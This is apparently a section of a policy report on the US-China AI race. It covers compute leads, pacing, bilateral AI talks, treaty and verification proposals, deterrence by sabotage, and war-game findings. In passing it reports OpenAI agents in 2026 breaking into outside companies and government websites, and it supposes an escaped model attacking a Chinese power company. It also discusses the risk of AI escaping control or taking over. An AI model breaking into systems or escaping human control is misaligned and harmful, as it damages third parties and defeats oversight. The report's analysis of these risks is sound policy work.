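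## The United States and China

The US government can order American companies to slow down, but not Chinese ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected an American pause for this reason in September. Whether the objection is right depends on how quickly a slowdown would use up the American lead and what China would do in the meantime.

### How far ahead the United States is

In August the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States led China in AI capabilities by about four to eight months. The comparisons of public models described earlier suggest a lead of about three to seven months, though unreleased models could make the true gap larger or smaller.

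The US lead in computing power is much larger. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper from the research group Forethought, puts it at about nine to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten to one. An older estimate in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share of computing capacity at 77% and China's at 12%, or about six to one.

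China will struggle to close this gap soon. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* says the Chinese chipmaker SMIC is still far behind Taiwan's TSMC, which relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML has managed to make. The project expects catching up to take many years, although smuggled chips help China in the meantime. On November 16, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers that can rent computing power to Chinese customers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

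### Whether the compute lead makes pacing affordable

Parrack uses "pacing" to mean running AI research below full speed while continuing to deploy AI. He argues that the United States is in a strong enough position to do this because its real advantage is a multiyear lead in compute, not a lead of a few months in research.

A lab with more compute can run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but doubling the compute doesn't double the speed of research. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart does research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. This is close to a square-root relationship, in which four times the compute doubles the speed.

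His estimate can be used to test the proposed caps on research compute. Suppose both labs spend 64% of their compute on capability research, as in the AI Futures Project's example, and only the American lab has to cut back.

| American lab's research share | Its speed relative to the Chinese lab | The same, if the Chinese lab had twice the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 19% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
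| 15% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

At 19% the two labs would do research at the same speed, so the American lab would keep its lead but stop extending it. At 15% it would lose about a month of its lead each year. By this calculation, the United States could accept a fairly strict cap without quickly losing its lead.

Parrack also points out that if China spent half its compute on research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left as China to run AI workers in the economy and the military.

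He adds that pacing may not slow development much overall, because rushing causes setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. This is the weakest part of the argument, since it relies on one company's setbacks in a single year, and a company with fewer accidents would presumably lose time by slowing down.

Parrack considers three objections to his argument. The first is that China might pool its compute when the United States can't. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national totals matter less than whether China can give one lab enough chips to match American capabilities. It judged that China had enough to match the leading American training runs when those used about 100,000 chips, but noted that a single frontier model may require millions by 2030. The last column of the table shows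 that pooling could make a large difference. If China's leading lab had twice the compute, an American lab under a 15% cap would lose four or five months of its lead each year, so a lead of four to eight months would last roughly one to two years.

The second objection is that export controls might fail while America slows down. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy with a license, because they were building their own supply. He added that they were probably many years behind. But weak demand for a second-tier chip is little evidence of how many of the best chips China would buy if it could.

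The third is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. The AI Futures Project answers that the country could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. But officials would have to notice in time. If they learned of China's progress six months late, a six-month lead could already be gone.

### Whether a slower America would slow China

The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. It attributes much of China's progress to algorithms that Americans discovered and to *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If the gap is four to eight months, China would close it in that time at its present speed, so the estimate implies that China would progress at between one third and two thirds of that speed without new American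 work to copy.

A rough estimate from Parrack's figures is that a Chinese lab with 3.5 times less compute than an American lab should do research at about half the speed and fall more than five months further behind each year. Yet Chinese models are only months behind. Copying is an obvious explanation, although Chinese labs may also use their compute more efficiently.

The benefit would depend on the kind of slowdown. A cap on research compute would delay new American models, leaving less for Chinese companies to copy. A waiting period doesn't delay sales, so a Chinese company could begin distilling a new American model the day it went on sale. The benefit would also shrink as Chinese companies caught up, because they would have less to copy.

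The risk of theft strengthens the case for slowing down. American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state, so if they race to superhuman AI, China could steal it soon afterwards. Parrack and the AI Futures Project both argue that the United States might protect its lead better by slowing research while it improves security. This is plausible only if companies use the time for security, as Anthropic said it would during its six-week delay.

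### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to slow it down. After Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed to government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first talks took place in September as part of trade negotiations.

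During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline and quotes statements from both governments that are nearly identical, except that the American one uses Trump's term "super intelligence".

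If an American model escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could use the channel to explain that this was an accident before Beijing treated it as an attack. Such an incident is plausible, since OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies and government websites in 2026. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel also could not verify a slowdown, because an incident report doesn't show how fast a country's research is going.

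Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the meeting on November 19, the presidents agreed to "minimum guardrails", but Trump said "we didn't get into the definition" (quoted in BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how this would work.

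Similar efforts have lapsed before. The two governments held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Trump and Xi expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

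China's public position is more favorable to safeguards than Trump's. In September, Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). China has also called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Neither statement is an offer to slow AI development, since a government can want AI under human control and still want it quickly.

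### A negotiated slowdown

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes an international agreement to control the pace of frontier AI development. The project thinks such an agreement could provide years or even decades of extra time, instead of about one year.

Verification would have to be much tougher than for a domestic rule. Auditors inside a company might be enough to catch it cheating, but a government can tamper with its own data centers and supply chains. Plan A would therefore modify data centers so that their chips could run existing models but not train new ones. It would also make all AI research public. This would make research easier to check and give each country less reason to pursue it, since its rival would get the results. Inspectors would still have to find undeclared chips, which the project calls "dark compute".

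The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, has drafted a stricter deal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

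MIRI's draft sets a low threshold for monitoring because a hidden cluster could reach the training limit quickly. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 1,000 of them would reach the limit in 29 days, while 16 would take about five years. Better algorithms would let a violator do more with the same chips, so the draft also bans research that brings superintelligence closer. That research would be harder for inspectors to detect than a data center.

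A country that left either agreement could move very fast, because it might have many chips ready to put back into research. The AI Futures Project proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to counter this danger. The name suggests that each side could destroy the other's chips if the agreement collapsed. MIRI's draft would let members respond to violations with measures ranging from trade restrictions to sabotage and, in extreme cases, military force.

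The strongest objection to a treaty is that neither government would sign it. The London think tank Chatham House argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights and training, and that the United States sees no reason to limit its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. Better technology might solve the first problem. A device that checks only whether chips are training a model need not reveal the model, and the AI Futures Project suggests using AI auditors whose memories inspectors could wipe afterwards. The American objection is harder to overcome because the government may not want a deal at all.

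### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a route that needs no treaty. They argue that a state trying to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Rivals could begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, escalate to physical attacks on data centers. The strategy is called mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

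Each country would have to learn, mostly through spying, how close its rival was to a decisive advantage. The penalty for getting too close would be sabotage, so they would not need to agree on fines or a court.

The main difficulty is that no one knows how close to a decisive advance is too close. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI progress is fairly continuous, and a company might make a decisive advance through better algorithms without building anything a spy satellite could see. A country might therefore act too late if it waited for certainty, or start a war over an ordinary commercial model if it acted on suspicion.

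Deterrence also conflicts with the security argument for pacing. A laboratory that is hard to steal from is probably hard to sabotage too, so if the United States protected its models better, it would also weaken China's threat of sabotage, which deterrence depends on. If both countries secured their laboratories against cyberattacks, only the most dangerous forms of sabotage might remain.

### Continued racing

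Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, examine the case for trying to get there first. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work. They identify four assumptions behind racing:

1. AGI is technically feasible soon.
2. A country that controls AGI when its rivals don't will have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world.
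3. National security and prosperity depend on which country gets that advantage.
4. Another country is racing or is likely to race.

A country racing to develop AI needs good intelligence about its rivals, because otherwise it can't tell whether it is far enough ahead to take time for safety work. It doesn't need inspectors, since there is no agreement to break.

The strongest objection to racing is that winning may not secure control, either over rivals or over the AI itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether AGI would give the winner a decisive advantage. If it doesn't, losing the race is much less frightening, because the losers can still catch up and may be able to resist the winner together. China also has nuclear weapons. With a six-month lead, the United States would have six months to turn better software into enough military power to overcome them, which seems a very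 short time even with help from AGI.

The case for racing depends heavily on how likely it is that building AGI first brings domination. Suppose, for illustration, that pacing raises the chance that China builds AGI first from 10% to 30%, but lowers the chance that AI escapes human control from 40% to 25%. If building AGI first always brings domination, pacing adds 20 percentage points of risk from China and removes 15 points of risk from AI. An American who thought Chinese domination was more than three quarters as bad as an AI takeover would then prefer to race. If building AGI first brings domination only half the time, pacing adds just 10 points of risk from China. Racing would make sense only to someone who thought Chinese domination was more than one and a half times as bad as an AI takeover, and few people would think that if a takeover might mean extinction.

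Racing also creates a reason for preventive war. The more firmly China believes that the first country to build AGI will dominate the other, the more reason it has to attack before the United States builds it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. But they consider such certainty implausible and add that each country can influence what the other does, as in the theory of mutual restraint between firms.

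A milder position is that the United States should keep its lead and negotiate from it. In a post describing two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic called for tighter export controls and action against Chinese distillation. It argued that if the United States has defended its compute advantage, it is most likely to engage successfully with China on safety. This is compatible with pacing if the compute lead is large enough to allow it. But these measures may also make China less willing to negotiate. The United States announced its latest chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

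### What role-play games found

The US-China race cannot be repeated to compare strategies, but people have simulated it in a game. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) describes 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players represented governments and technology companies competing to build radically transformative AI. An independent interviewer then asked the three lead facilitators what they had seen.

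The facilitators reported that cooperation was hard and usually happened only when governments imposed it, for example by nationalizing companies or forming partnerships with them. Deception was common even after players agreed to slow down and focus on safety. Companies often stressed safety to governments while giving it a low priority internally. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events in all the games.

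Players usually split into American and Chinese blocs, and the losing bloc often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. This supports the idea that countries would try to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, but also suggests that the threat often fails to deter the bid. Several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, which is consistent with doubts that one winner would control everyone else.

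Good outcomes almost always required coordination. The facilitators also came to believe that agreements protecting each state's autonomy were critical to success. A country that expects to stay independent has less reason to take big risks to win the race.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The findings are the judgments of three people who ran the games, not a count of how often each strategy succeeded. The designers built a race into the game, so it can't show whether a race is inevitable. Players also risk nothing when they deceive one another or start an imaginary war, whereas real leaders would face the consequences. But real governments have much more time to negotiate than the few hours players get.

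### Whether agreement needs a crisis first

Chatham House argues that rapid progress on international AI governance may become politically possible only when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. The Chernobyl disaster led to international norms on nuclear safety, and the 2008 financial crisis led to stronger capital requirements for banks. Experts had long understood the risks in both cases, but governments acted only after a visible failure.

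The events of 2026 partly support this view. After OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, the United States and China set up an incident channel, and American companies signed the White House Accord. The attacks did little physical or economic harm, and the response was modest. A larger disaster might produce a stronger agreement, but these events do not show that it would.

But an AI disaster might be too large to recover from, or might happen too quickly for governments to respond. A smaller one could intensify the race if each country thought its own AI was safer. Countries have also agreed to limits without a disaster. In the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a ban on military bases in Antarctica, although they gave up far less than the United States and China would by slowing AI.

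Chatham House does not recommend simply waiting. It warns that crises often produce governance, but not reliably good governance, and that much depends on the technical and institutional work done beforehand. In an example from the AI Futures Project, if a crisis forced a sudden pause before inspectors could reliably monitor chips, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips temporarily. With preparation, the chips could keep serving customers.

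On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The deadline is ambitious for the UN, whose need for consensus tends to weaken agreements. It may still be too late for the AI race, because if effort at the frontier doubles every nine months, it will be about two and a half times as large by then. Earlier that month, neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call, which asked far less of them.
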